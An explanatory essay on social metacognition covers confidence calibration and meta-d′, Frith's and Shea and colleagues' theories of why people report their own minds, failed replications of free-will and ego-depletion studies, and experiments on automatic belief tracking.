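# Metacognition in social interaction: how agents model each other's beliefs and confidence, and why this matters for cooperation

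## What metacognition, mentalizing and confidence are

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. A driver who doubts his memory of the route and checks the map is using it. Psychologists first studied metacognition to improve learning and memory, but it also has a social side. The psychologist Chris Frith argues that people can report on their own minds mainly because such reports help them act and decide together.

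Suppose two neighbours, Anna and Ben, see a car drive off after a collision at dusk. Anna thinks it was green, Ben thinks it was blue, and the police want one description. If they share only the colours, they can do little better than pick one at random. If Anna adds that she is nearly certain and Ben that he is half guessing, they have a reason to settle on green. But if Anna is nearly certain about everything, including the things she gets wrong, Ben can learn nothing from her certainty. Ben may also know that Anna saw the car only under an orange street lamp, and work out that the light could have made a blue car look green to her. Each of them therefore has to estimate what the other believes, why they believe it, and how far to trust the other's judgement and their own.

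People gain from such exchanges. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, cites experiments in which people who discussed what they had seen detected sensory signals more accurately, even though nobody told them when they were right. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*, name medical diagnosis and jury verdicts as decisions in which a person's stated confidence can have serious consequences.

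### Knowing one's own mind and other people's

A 1990 model by Nelson and Narens, which Friedemann and colleagues describe as influential, divides cognition into two levels. Remembering, seeing and deciding take place on the lower level. The upper level receives information about how these processes are going (monitoring) and adjusts them (control). For example, someone with an actor's name on the "tip of the tongue" cannot produce it but feels sure of knowing it, and that feeling is a product of monitoring. Because of the feeling, she goes through the alphabet trying names that begin with each letter, and that search is control.

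Mentalizing, or theory of mind, means taking account of another person's beliefs, desires and intentions to predict what they will do. Frith treats it as metacognition applied to someone else, with the same two parts, monitoring and control. We monitor the other person's mental state and use the result to predict their behaviour. The parallel is closer for monitoring than for control, because predicting what someone will say does not regulate their thinking.

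The standard test of mentalizing is the false-belief task. A child hears that Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. To answer correctly that he will look in the cupboard, the child has to set aside what she knows and reason from what Maxi believes. The test uses a false belief because, if Maxi's belief were true, a child could answer correctly by naming the chocolate's real location, without considering what he believes.

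Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies of such tasks in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. At two and a half years, children gave the wrong answer more than 80 per cent of the time. At three years and eight months they were right half the time, and a year later about 75 per cent of the time. The youngest children consistently predicted that Maxi would look in the drawer, whereas guessing between the two places would have made them right half the time. It made no difference whether Maxi was a puppet, a picture or a real person. Children pass sooner in some countries than in others, but the entry on theory of mind in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes the same progression from consistent error to consistent success worldwide.

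It is less certain how much passing the false-belief test at four or five proves. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* describes a version in which Fabricius and colleagues added a third hiding place. Maxi puts the chocolate in a blue box, his mother moves it to a green one, and there is also a red box. Young children chose blue half the time and red half the time. They seem to have understood that Maxi would go wrong but not what he believed, which is enough to get the right answer when there are only two boxes. On this view, children don't really understand false belief until six or seven. That would change the age at which they acquire this understanding, but not the finding that they have to acquire it.

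Children can also be wrong about their own earlier beliefs. An experimenter shows a child a crayon box, lets her find sweets inside, and asks what she thought was in it before she looked. Many three-year-olds answer "sweets". Wellman and colleagues found this question about as hard as the question of what another child would think, which fits the idea that children use a single understanding of belief for themselves and others. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, later combined a larger set of studies and found that three-year-olds did better on their own past belief, while older preschoolers did better on the other child's. *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding* (2026) reported an advantage for the child's own belief in a group with an average age of about four and a half, when Sobel's pattern would suggest the reverse. The two abilities clearly develop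 at around the same time, but it is still an open question whether they are one ability.

All these tasks require explicit processes, which produce something the person can report. Implicit processes run automatically and without awareness. Frith illustrates the difference with an experiment in which the experimenters secretly corrected some of skilled typists' errors on the screen and inserted others. The typists slowed down after their real errors, including the corrected ones, but not after the inserted ones. Yet many of them took the blame for the inserted errors and did not know that some of their own had been corrected. Frith leaves open whether this automatic monitoring counts as metacognition. He also holds that mentalizing has an implicit form, through which people adjust to what others know without being able to report doing so. Anna and Ben can discuss only what they can report,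 so the measures below all apply to explicit judgements.

### Confidence, calibration and sensitivity

Confidence is an agent's estimate of the probability that its own judgement is correct. Experimenters usually ask for it straight after each answer, as a number, a point on a scale or a bet. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements at that confidence that are correct. If it rains on 60 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance of rain, her forecasts at that level are calibrated. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates an agent's correct judgements from its wrong ones.

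An example shows the difference between the two. Anna and Ben each answer 100 four-option quiz questions and get 70 right. Anna calls some of her answers "sure" and the rest "unsure", while Ben says "70 per cent" every time.

| What they say | Times said | Answers right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: "sure" | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Anna: "unsure" | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Ben: "70 per cent" | 100 | 70 | 70% |

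Ben is perfectly calibrated, but his labels don't show which of his answers to check, because he gives the same label to right and wrong ones. Anna's labels do help, because her answers are right nine times in ten when she says "sure" and four times in ten when she says "unsure". Whether she is calibrated depends on what she means by those words. If "sure" means 90 per cent and "unsure" means 40, she is calibrated too. If she means 100 and 50, she is overconfident by ten points at both levels, but her labels are just as useful for telling her right answers from her wrong ones.

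Anna and Ben can do better together than alone if they use Anna's answer whenever she is sure and Ben's whenever she is not. If Ben does as well on the questions Anna finds hard as on the others, they get 54 right from Anna's 60 questions and about 28 from Ben's 40. That makes 82, compared with 70 for either of them alone. The gain depends on Anna's ability to tell her good answers from her bad ones. If she, like Ben, had said "70 per cent" every time, the pair would have had no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

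The same distinction has an exact form in the study of forecasts, which Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set beside the psychologists' measures. Score each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average of these scores is the Brier score, and lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

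O is c̄(1 − c̄), where c̄ is the overall share of right answers, and it depends only on how well the person did. The other two parts group the N answers by stated confidence. If N_j answers received the stated probability f_j, and a share c̄_j of them were right, then

C = (1/N) Σ N_j (f_j − c̄_j)²

R = (1/N) Σ N_j (c̄_j − c̄)²

C is the calibration error, so 0 is perfect. R, the resolution, is large when accuracy differs widely between confidence levels. O is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both neighbours. Ben has C = 0 and R = 0, so he scores 0.21. If "sure" means 90% and "unsure" means 40%, Anna has C = 0 and R = 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, so she scores 0.15. If her words mean 100% and 50%, C rises to 0.01 and her score to 0.16, which is still better than Ben's.

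The opposite of Ben's case is also possible. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), which applies these measures to language models, describes a hypothetical person who reports 100 per cent confidence in every right answer and 99 per cent in every wrong one. This person's sensitivity is perfect, but their calibration on the wrong answers is about as bad as it can be. A partner who knew what the two ratings meant could use them to tell right answers from wrong ones, but a partner who took them at face value would believe every answer.

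### d′, meta-d′ and their ratio

Anna called 54 of her 70 right answers "sure" (77 per cent), and 6 of her 30 wrong ones (20 per cent). The wider this gap, the greater her sensitivity. Researchers often summarise sensitivity as an area under a curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The area is 0.79 for Anna and 0.5 for Ben, whose confidence gives no information about which of his answers are right.

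Such a figure depends on task performance as well as self-knowledge. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who performs a two-choice task at chance. Half the answers are right, but only by luck, and introspection cannot identify which ones. Sensitivity therefore has to be zero, however good the person's metacognition is. More generally, the same person looks better at metacognition when the task is easier, so a fair comparison between people has to account for how well each of them did the task.

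Researchers measure performance with d′ (read "d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. For example, a person might see dim patches of colour one at a time and have to say whether each is green or blue. Each patch leaves an impression somewhere on a line from greenish to bluish, but the eye and brain are noisy, so the same colour does not always leave the same impression. The impressions from green patches form one bell curve along the line, those from blue patches form another, and the two overlap. d′ is the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations, and it is 0 for someone who cannot tell the colours apart. To estimate it, researchers take the share of green patches the person calls green and the share of blue patches the person wrongly calls green, convert each into a position on the standard bell curve, and subtract the second from the first. If the shares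 are 84 and 16 per cent, d′ is about 2. A habit of saying "green" when in doubt would change the percentage of right answers but not d′.

Putting Anna's 77 and 20 per cent into the same formula would give a wrong result, because the signals behind right and wrong answers do not form two equal bell curves, even when the signals behind green and blue do. Maniscalco and Lau instead considered an ideal observer, whose confidence draws on all the evidence that went into the decision. In the theory, this observer's d′ determines how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that the ideal observer would need to produce the real person's confidence ratings.

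Meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, so their ratio, meta-d′/d′, can measure metacognitive efficiency, which is metacognitive sensitivity relative to task performance. A ratio of 1 means that the person used all the evidence behind their decision when rating their confidence. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, and 30 per cent of the evidence was lost between the decision and the confidence rating. Servajean and Servajean note that the ratio can exceed 1 when more information arrives between the answer and the rating.

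A person with a high ratio is not necessarily a useful partner. Someone with a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 1 is perfectly efficient, yet her confidence separates right from wrong less well than that of the person with a meta-d′ of 1.4. Ben should consider Anna's sensitivity when deciding whether to believe her about the car, but a psychologist needs the ratio to tell whether she is good at judging her own mind or merely good at seeing colours. Fleming and Lau apply this distinction to Kruger and Dunning's finding that the worst performers on a test misjudge their own performance the most. Poor performers may be inefficient, or they may only have less evidence to go on. Distinguishing these explanations requires a confidence rating for each answer, not just a single overall self-rating.

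The ratio's scores are inconsistent from day to day, which weakens any claim about who is good at metacognition. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) examined 17 measures and compared the scores of 70 people across six days of testing. The ratio's agreement between days was 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400, on a scale where 1 is perfect and values under 0.5 count as poor. People's average confidence was much more stable, with agreement above 0.86.

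The correction for task difficulty is also incomplete. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) analysed data from 6,912 people and found no measure fully independent of performance. Rahnev found the ratio's remaining dependence small, and far smaller than that of meta-d′ alone. Most of the measures, including the ratio, also apply only to tasks with two possible answers, which would rule out Anna and Ben's quiz. Low agreement between days matters most for studies that rank people or correlate their scores with something else about them, and much less for experiments that compare the same people under two conditions.

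## Frith's account: why people can report their own thoughts

People can usually say how sure they are of a judgement, and in his 2012 paper Frith tries to explain why. The brain monitors and corrects much behaviour without producing anything a person could report, so it is not obvious what reporting adds. Frith proposes that the main function of reporting, and possibly its only one, is to improve how people deal with each other.

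Frith argues that people's reports about their own minds are more useful for sharing with others than for guiding their own behaviour. Automatic processes already let people correct their actions and coordinate with a partner without such reports. People are also often wrong about why they acted as they did, and the feeling of deciding can arrive after the brain has begun to prepare the action. When people exchange reports, however, they can compare how sure they are and hold each other responsible for what they do. Frith argues that these exchanges make people's accounts of the world and of themselves more accurate.

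### Self and other, implicit and explicit

Frith sorts metacognition by whose mind it concerns and by whether the person can report the result. That gives four combinations:

| | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| One's own mind | A typist slows down after an error she does not know she made | Anna says she is nearly certain that the car was green |
| Another person's mind | Someone automatically adjusts to what a partner can see or is trying to do | A child explains that Maxi looked in the cupboard because he did not know about the move |

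Frith treats explicitly explaining other people's actions and explaining one's own as a single ability. At about the age when children can explain Maxi's mistake, they also start to explain their own mistakes by saying what they did not know. In both cases, they name the beliefs and desires that they think lie behind an action. By this definition, even a false explanation of one's own behaviour counts as explicit metacognition, and Frith's argument depends on false explanations being common.

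### The we-mode

Partners often coordinate without discussing anything or noticing that they are adjusting to each other. Frith calls this the we-mode, a term he takes from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, who contrasts it with the I-mode. In the we-mode, people automatically take account of their partners' knowledge and goals. Frith's evidence comes from experiments in which people respond more slowly because someone nearby sees something different or is doing the other half of the task. Attending to that person only hinders them, so he infers that they cannot help it, though the same habit would help in joint work.

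Frith also suggests a mechanism. Nobody can attend to everything, so the brain gives each object a value that depends on how relevant it is to the current goal and whether the person can act on it. An object out of reach gets a low value. When people work together, Frith proposes, each person's values move towards something like the group's average. Suppose Anna and Ben are cooking. A jar on a shelf that only Ben can reach becomes more prominent for Anna, because one of them can fetch it. A jar that Anna can see and Ben cannot becomes less prominent for her, so she may overlook it. Frith thinks the same process could explain why groups tend to discuss information that everybody already had and neglect what only one member knows.

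None of this requires Anna to think "Ben doesn't know about that jar." Frith concedes that one could therefore refuse to call it mentalizing, since people are only behaving as if they represented each other's beliefs. This fits his larger argument, because it means that much cooperation requires no reportable thoughts about minds. The shifting values are a hypothesis, though. The reaction-time experiments show that another person's presence can interfere with a task, but they don't show that the brain averages values across a group.

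### People explain choices they did not make

The typists slowed down only after their real errors, yet many were wrong about which errors were theirs. Frith also describes an experiment in which people tasted two jams and chose one. The experimenters then asked them to taste the chosen jam again and explain why they had preferred it, but sometimes secretly gave them the rejected jam instead. In more than half of these swaps, the tasters did not notice and went on to justify a choice they had not made.

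Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in a 1977 review that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, although they may know what those processes produced. The jam tasters lost track even of their choice. Frith concludes that people seem to care more about explaining their decisions than about checking what they decided.

Frith regards this readiness to give reasons as an advantage, even when the reasons are false. A group can only question or correct a reason that someone has given, and people who waited until they reliably knew their own motives would have little to say.

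The feeling of deciding is also a poor guide to how an action came about. In an experiment by Benjamin Libet and colleagues, people lifted a finger whenever they felt the urge and noted when the urge came. Brain activity associated with voluntary movement began about 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Some writers argue from this result that free will is an illusion, and others dispute this. Frith needs only the weaker conclusion that people can act without reflecting on the action, which leaves him to explain what the reflection is for.

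### Responsibility and punishment

Frith's answer begins with an illusion of timing, in which people perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together than they are. Involuntary movements do not produce this illusion. Frith holds that it helps to create the sense of agency, the experience of having brought something about, and that a sense of responsibility comes with it. People regret a bad outcome more when they intended the act that led to it than when it was an accident, and they make the same distinction when they blame others.

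Frith argues that this distinction helps groups to share resources, and he illustrates it with a public goods game. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and may put coins into a pool, which the organiser doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone contributes all their coins, each player ends with 20. If one player keeps his 10, the organiser doubles the pool from 30 to 60 and each player receives 15, so the free rider ends with 25 and the others with 15. Once players notice this, they tend to stop contributing. They contribute more if they can fine free riders, even though they must pay to impose a fine.

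Frith describes a study by Singer in which some players decided freely how much to give and others followed written instructions. Giving little harmed the group equally in both cases, but the other players did not punish those who had followed instructions. Frith takes this as evidence that the experience of agency plays a critical role in maintaining cooperation.

The result supports part of that conclusion by showing that people consider whether someone had a choice before they spend money on punishing him. A further experiment would be needed to show that groups which make this distinction cooperate more than groups which punish every shortfall. They plausibly might, because a fine can change the next decision of someone who is free to decide, but not of someone who is reading from a sheet.

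### How discussion might make up for poor self-knowledge

People know little about the causes of their own behaviour, but Frith thinks that discussing it tends to correct their mistakes rather than spread them. He cites evidence that people recognise the causes of other people's behaviour more accurately than the causes of their own, so a partner can point out causes that introspection misses. He also relies on the experiments in which pairs of observers got better at detecting faint signals by discussing them.

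Frith suggests that, over longer periods, the beliefs people form in this way become the norms of a group, including beliefs about who is responsible for what and how people should make decisions. Beliefs that lead to better decisions should last longer, and Frith's "intuition" is that the surviving beliefs will also describe the underlying mental processes more closely. He speculates that explicit metacognition starts as a blank slate, which people fill through conversation, stories and pictures. Even the experience of being a rational agent may be a product of culture, since claiming to be rational is a good way to justify oneself. People cannot directly observe their own mental processes, so they are very open to such influences, and only their dealings with the physical world constrain their beliefs.

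Chris Frith and the psychologist Uta Frith returned to the social side of the mind at book length in *What Makes Us Social?* (2023).

The step from useful beliefs to true ones is the weakest in the argument. A group whose members believed that anger always ruins judgement might make better decisions because they waited until they were calm, even if the belief were false half the time. The experiments with faint signals don't justify this step, because both observers judge the same signal, and when it appeared affects what each of them sees. When a taster explains why he chose a jam, neither he nor his listener can observe the cause. She may notice that he always picks the sweetest one, which would help, but their agreement is still much weaker evidence than agreement between two observers of the same signal.

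### Why one brain cannot learn from another's signals

Two years later, in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt, Frith and three colleagues proposed a version that depends less on people being right about their reasons. They begin with the familiar division of thinking into two systems. System 1 covers processes that run quickly and automatically, often side by side, and need no working memory. System 2 is slower, handles one thing at a time, depends on working memory and is conscious. Its contents are available for speech and reasoning.

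They also define metacognition more narrowly than many researchers do. A process counts only if it uses a representation of some property of another mental process, such as its reliability. Their example is a group of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to the length of a line. The average of their firing rates indicates the length, and the spread indicates how closely the neurons agree. If one group signals lengths of 9, 10 and 11 centimetres and another signals 5, 10 and 15, both average 10, but the first estimate should be trusted more. The spread is metacognitive information whether or not the brain uses it. It becomes a metacognitive representation when the brain uses it to decide how much weight to give the estimate.

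That example involves no awareness, and Shea and colleagues find that system 1 metacognition is widespread. They cite a patient who adapted to the difficulty of a task without consciously experiencing mental effort. Many animals also decline difficult choices when they can. This makes conscious metacognition puzzling. If the brain can monitor its own reliability and act on the result without awareness, people must gain something else from being able to think "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful".

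Being able to report one's own thoughts becomes useful when a task involves more than one brain. Suppose Anna is walking home at dusk and hears a car that she can barely see. Her brain has learned from long experience to rely less on vision and more on hearing in poor light. It can do this because it receives the signals from both her eyes and ears, along with information about how noisy those signals are. Now suppose that Anna sees the car and Ben hears it. Ben's brain cannot learn to discount Anna's eyesight at dusk because it has no direct access to the noise in her visual signals. She has to select information about that noise and put it into a form he can use, for instance by saying that she only caught a glimpse.

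Shea and colleagues call the result supra-personal cognitive control, in which two or more people's perception and action are controlled using the metacognitive information they share. They propose that System 2 metacognition exists to make that information available. Not all joint action requires such information. For example, two people can rock their chairs in time by attending to each other's movements, without any information about how reliable either person's perception is.

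Frith had pointed out in 2012 that a partner can judge someone's confidence from the speed and vigour of her behaviour, perhaps even more accurately than she can herself. If Anna hesitates before she says "green", Ben can infer that she is unsure, even though she has not chosen to tell him. So the argument shows that deliberate reports add to what partners can already observe, but experiments are needed to measure how much they add.

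### Reporting, interpreting and inferring

In this account, people use System 2 metacognition in three ways. First, it lets them report a metacognitive representation, as when Anna says that she is unsure. Second, it lets them work out what the representation means for action. Anna's doubt might be a reason to look again, start over, or go along with Ben. Third, when no single signal gives the answer, it lets them infer one from several weaker cues. Ben may notice that he took a long time to answer and lower his confidence because he has learned that his slow answers are often wrong.

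Shea and colleagues expect direct reports to track accuracy fairly closely and inferred ones to be wrong more often. They count confidence about something just seen as direct, and predictions about how easy some material will be to learn as inferred. Because working memory is limited, people can handle only a few such representations at once. Some evidence suggests that under mental load they stop weighing several cues and rely on one summary. A summary is easy to pass on, but it leaves out detail. If Anna says she is "fairly sure" of a car's colour, Ben learns how far she trusts her judgement, but not that she saw the car under an orange street lamp.

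This account also helps with the problem of poor self-knowledge. People are very wrong about the visual information they use to catch a ball, but according to Shea and colleagues, they can still share metacognitive information that improves their joint performance, as tennis partners do. A player who shouts "mine" needs to know whether she is likely to reach the ball, but not how her brain works that out. The jam tasters failed to track their choices and the reasons for them, but this counts less against reports of confidence than against reports of motives.

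Sharing can also work across time, when people teach each other what a feeling of doubt means and what to do about it. For example, someone who runs out of ideas while naming as many animals as possible can learn to go through farm animals and then pets. The teacher then influences how the pupil searches memory on the next attempt without taking part in it.

Shea and colleagues contrast their proposal with the older idea that metacognition is for mentalizing. On the older view, which they admit to caricaturing, metacognition allows one person to infer that another has seen a rabbit. On theirs, its purpose is to allow the person looking at the rabbit to tell the other that his current perception of it is reliable. In 2012 Frith had grouped mentalizing and self-monitoring as two applications of one ability. The 2014 paper keeps the social purpose but puts the main emphasis on what people reveal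 about themselves.

### Three strengths of the claim

Shea and colleagues distinguish several meanings of the claim that system 2 metacognition is "for" supra-personal control. The modest one is that system 2 metacognition contributes to people's success in coordinating their perception and action. A bolder one is that it evolved because it allowed people to cooperate in more complex ways. Using it alone, as when the driver doubts his memory of the route and checks the map, would then be a later side effect. The most radical version, which they mention without defending, is that all of system 2 evolved for sharing metacognitive information.

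Selection could have worked on genes or on culture. If it worked mainly on genes, metacognition should develop early, without teaching, and in much the same way across societies. If metacognition develops differently, culture probably played a larger part.

The modest claim leads to predictions that do not depend on any view about evolution. If an experimenter stops two people from discussing how sure they are during a new joint task, their performance should suffer in a way that it would not if they were stopped from discussing the task itself. Giving them something else to keep in mind should also harm their performance, by making the confidence they report to each other less accurate or less varied. This extra load should matter much less in a well-practised task that both can do automatically.

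Even if all these predictions came true, the bolder claim would not follow, because a trait can be useful for something other than its original function. Explicit doubt has an obvious private use, as in the example of the driver with the map, and its usefulness to a partner cannot settle which use came first. Shea and colleagues say that the evidence for their hypothesis is still limited.

### The studies on free will and willpower

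Both papers depend on the claim that people's beliefs about their own minds affect what they do. Frith supports this claim with research on free will and willpower, and Shea and colleagues cite work from the same two areas. Shea and colleagues say there was some preliminary evidence for two key components of their hypothesis, one of which is that instructions and beliefs influence system 2 metacognition. Much of the cited research has since held up poorly.

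Vohs and Schooler reported in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008) that students cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion. Thirty students read one of two passages by the scientist Francis Crick, one arguing against free will and the other not mentioning it. They then did 20 mental arithmetic problems on a computer and were told that a fault would make each answer appear unless they pressed the space bar. Students who had read the argument against free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, and the others 9.7 times. These figures give a large difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations.

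Doing nothing counted as cheating in this experiment, so the passage may have made students passive rather than dishonest. Vohs and Schooler recognised this problem and ran a second experiment with 122 students, some of whom marked their own tests and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. Those who had read statements against free will took more money. Because the students shredded their answer sheets, the researchers knew only each group's total and could not tell whether many people had cheated or only one or two.

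Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated the first experiment with 621 people. The difference in cheating was 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.22. Giving some participants an easier version of the argument and a more reliable questionnaire about free will did not change the outcome. The reading barely altered anyone's belief in free will, so the experiment could not show what happens when belief does change. Participants who believed less in free will were no more likely to cheat. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 2008 study, all recorded as failures, although two are reports from the Many Labs 5 project.

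The broadest evidence comes from *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Schooler, who had helped to run the original study, was a co-author. Arguments against free will weakened people's belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations on average. In the eight experiments that measured cheating, the average effect was 0.39, but the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.91, so the true effect could easily be zero. The smaller studies tended to report effects and the larger ones did not, which can happen when small studies that find no effect go unpublished. Correcting for this pattern reduced the estimate to zero.

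In the three experiments that confirmed the reading had changed people's beliefs, the effect on cheating was large, at 0.94. A defender of the original finding could argue that cheating should increase only where beliefs have changed. But three of the four measurements behind that figure came from the 2008 paper itself, so they offer little independent support. Genschow and colleagues do not claim to have proved that beliefs about free will have no effect. A separate analysis of 49 experiments on behaviour, attitudes and thinking found no clear evidence either way.

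They also looked at punishment, which bears on Frith's argument about responsibility. If people punish only those they hold responsible, we might expect an argument against free will to make them more lenient. Across nine experiments, the effect was small (−0.15) and not reliable. This doesn't undermine the findings from Singer's game, because her players were responding to whether a particular person had a choice, and people can care about that whatever they believe about free will in general.

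The willpower research began with the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited resource. In an early experiment, people who had to eat radishes and leave the chocolates in front of them gave up sooner on later tasks. Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton reported in 2010 that the effect depends on what people believe about willpower. After exerting themselves, people led to think that effort uses up willpower persisted less than those led to think that practice strengthens it. Frith saw this as a second case in which an idea about the mind changed how it worked.

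The depletion effect is in doubt. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of it in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people. In some laboratories, participants crossed out letters in a text and then worked on unsolvable puzzles. In others, they wrote a story, with or without difficult restrictions, and then answered questions that required careful estimates. Exerting self-control on the first task made a difference of 0.06 standard deviations on the second, which was not significant. When the researchers included the 30 per cent of participants they had excluded under preregistered rules, the difference became significant but was still only 0.08. In an exploratory analysis, the effect was no larger for people who believed that willpower is limited.

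In *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023) repeated the first of the 2010 studies, which had 60 participants. They found no depletion and no sign that beliefs about willpower made a difference. *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset* (2023), an opinion article, calls the existing evidence "weak at best".

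Vohs and colleagues and Carruth and colleagues measured beliefs that people already held, but Frith also relied on an experiment that changed people's beliefs. That experiment had 46 students, according to Science News' *Sometimes a failure to replicate a study isn’t a failure at all*. The later results make its finding less likely but don't test it directly. Job still believes in ego depletion but thinks it depends on culture and context. In 2017, she and Krishna Savani reported that participants from India persisted longer on a task after exerting self-control on another. If that result held up in a study as large as the one across 36 laboratories, it would be just the kind of cultural influence Frith has in mind.

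### What the argument loses without them

Free will and willpower were Frith's two examples of how discussing the nature of action can change behaviour. Without them, he has no good experimental evidence that accepting a general theory of the mind changes what people do. This also weakens his account of culture, which supposes that groups keep the beliefs that lead to better decisions. If a belief about the will doesn't affect anyone's decisions, a group gains nothing from having a more accurate one, and there is no reason for accurate beliefs to prevail.

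Even if the studies had held up, they would have supported only part of Frith's argument. The students in the cheating experiment would have changed their behaviour after reading a claim that philosophers still dispute. That would show that people's beliefs about their minds can influence how they behave, but not that discussion makes those beliefs more accurate.

This is less of a problem for Shea and colleagues, who can still point to practical advice, such as the instruction to think of farm animals and then pets. Someone who hears that instruction knows what to do next, while reading that free will is an illusion gives little such guidance. People may learn to control their thinking from specific strategies like this and very little from general theories about the will. In that case, culture could still shape metacognition, but in a more limited way than Frith described.

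The claim about confidence does not depend on any of these studies. When Anna tells Ben that she barely saw the car, he can give her judgement less weight, whatever either of them believes about free will. Whether pairs gain from such exchanges depends on how well people report their confidence and how well their partners use it.

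## How people keep track of what others believe

Frith's we-mode requires partners to take account of each other's knowledge and goals without trying to. People can also deliberately work out what someone believes, as Ben does when he reasons that an orange street lamp misled Anna. Nobody doubts that people can do this, so researchers study how they do it and where they go wrong. Psychologists still disagree about whether people also track beliefs automatically, and most of the evidence on that question consists of delays of a fraction of a second and records of where people look.

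A process is automatic in this sense if it runs even when the person has no use for it. To test for this, experimenters give people a task in which someone else's mental state is irrelevant and check whether that mental state affects the results anyway.

### Three experiments on automatic tracking

In a task used by Natalie Sebanz and colleagues, a person presses the left button if a coloured signal is red and the right button if it is green. The signal also points left or right. The direction is irrelevant to the task, but people respond faster when it matches the side of the correct button. If they do only half the task, pressing the left button for red and doing nothing for green, the direction no longer affects their speed. Sebanz and colleagues then added a second person to press the right button for green. The first person still responded only to red, but she was again slower when the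 signal pointed away from her button. Frith concludes that people working side by side cannot help representing each other's half of the task.

Dana Samson and colleagues showed people a picture of a room with discs on the walls and a human figure standing in it. The viewers could see every disc, but the figure could not see any behind its back. Even when asked only how many discs they themselves could see, people took longer to answer if the figure could see a different number. Giving them a second mental task at the same time did not change this effect, which Frith takes as a sign that it is automatic.

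Ágnes Kovács and colleagues tested whether people track what others believe, as well as what they can see. Adults watched short films in which a ball rolled behind a screen and sometimes came out again and left the scene. A Smurf also watched but went away partway through, so he could return believing the ball was behind the screen when the viewer had seen it leave. The screen then dropped, and viewers pressed a key if the ball was there. The ball was there in half the films, regardless of what had happened earlier, so it sometimes appeared after viewers had seen it leave. They reacted faster to this unexpected ball when the Smurf believed it was there than when he had also seen it leave. Seven-month-old infants spent less time looking at the unexpected ball when the Smurf believed it was there, as though it surprised them less. If infants were following the Smurf's belief, they could track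 false beliefs years before they could explain Maxi's mistake about the chocolate.

### Explanations without mind-reading

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that general processes of attention and memory can produce results like these. She calls this submentalizing. In her account, people behave as if they were tracking someone's mind when they are only responding to where things are, which way they point and when they move. If she is right, an object without a mind should often have the same effect as a person.

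Heyes and colleagues replaced the figure in Samson's room with an arrow, and people were again slower when it pointed towards only some of the discs. A figure that faces one wall may simply draw attention to that wall, so that viewers start with the discs there and take longer to notice the rest. Thomas Dolk and colleagues replaced the second person in Sebanz's task with a waving cat ornament, and the effect of direction appeared again. Someone with a single button has no reason to think of it as the left one until something noticeable happens on her right. Her button is then the left one by comparison, and a signal that points right conflicts with it.

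An arrow and a human figure might slow people for different reasons, so these results do not prove that people ignore their partners' minds. A better test keeps the figure but blocks its view with a barrier or opaque goggles. In some of these tests the delay disappeared, as it should if people were tracking what the figure saw, but in others it remained. Still, Frith inferred mental tracking from the delays themselves, and that inference fails if an object with no mind, such as a cat ornament, can also cause them.

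### The ball and the Smurf again

The Kovács experiment matters most here because it is the only one of the three about false beliefs. In *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind* (2015), Phillips and colleagues repeated the adult version three times, online and in the laboratory, with 150 people in all. Each time they found the original effect, at about the same size. But when viewers correctly expected the ball, they were slower if the Smurf expected it too, and they should have been faster if his belief helped them detect the ball.

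Phillips and colleagues then asked people to press a key when the ball was missing, which should have changed the effect of the Smurf's beliefs. People who had seen the ball leave should now have been faster if the Smurf had seen it leave too, but they were slower. In another version, a wall always blocked the Smurf's view of the ball, yet the pattern of reaction times stayed much the same.

The cause appears to have been the timing of a key press. To make sure that people were paying attention, Kovács had told them to press a key when the Smurf left. The Smurf left later in films where he and the viewer would end up with the same belief, because he had to stay for the ball's last move. People are slower to make a quick response if they have just made another one, so a late key press would have slowed their reaction to the ball.

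When Phillips and colleagues removed this key press, the pattern vanished in one experiment and shrank by more than half in another. Without the key press, people might have stopped watching the film closely, so the researchers also ran a version with a lamp in place of the Smurf. Viewers pressed the key when the lamp came on, which happened at the moments when the Smurf would have left. The pattern returned, even though the film had no character who could hold a belief. In another version, the Smurf was back but the lamp's timing no longer depended on his beliefs, and the pattern disappeared.

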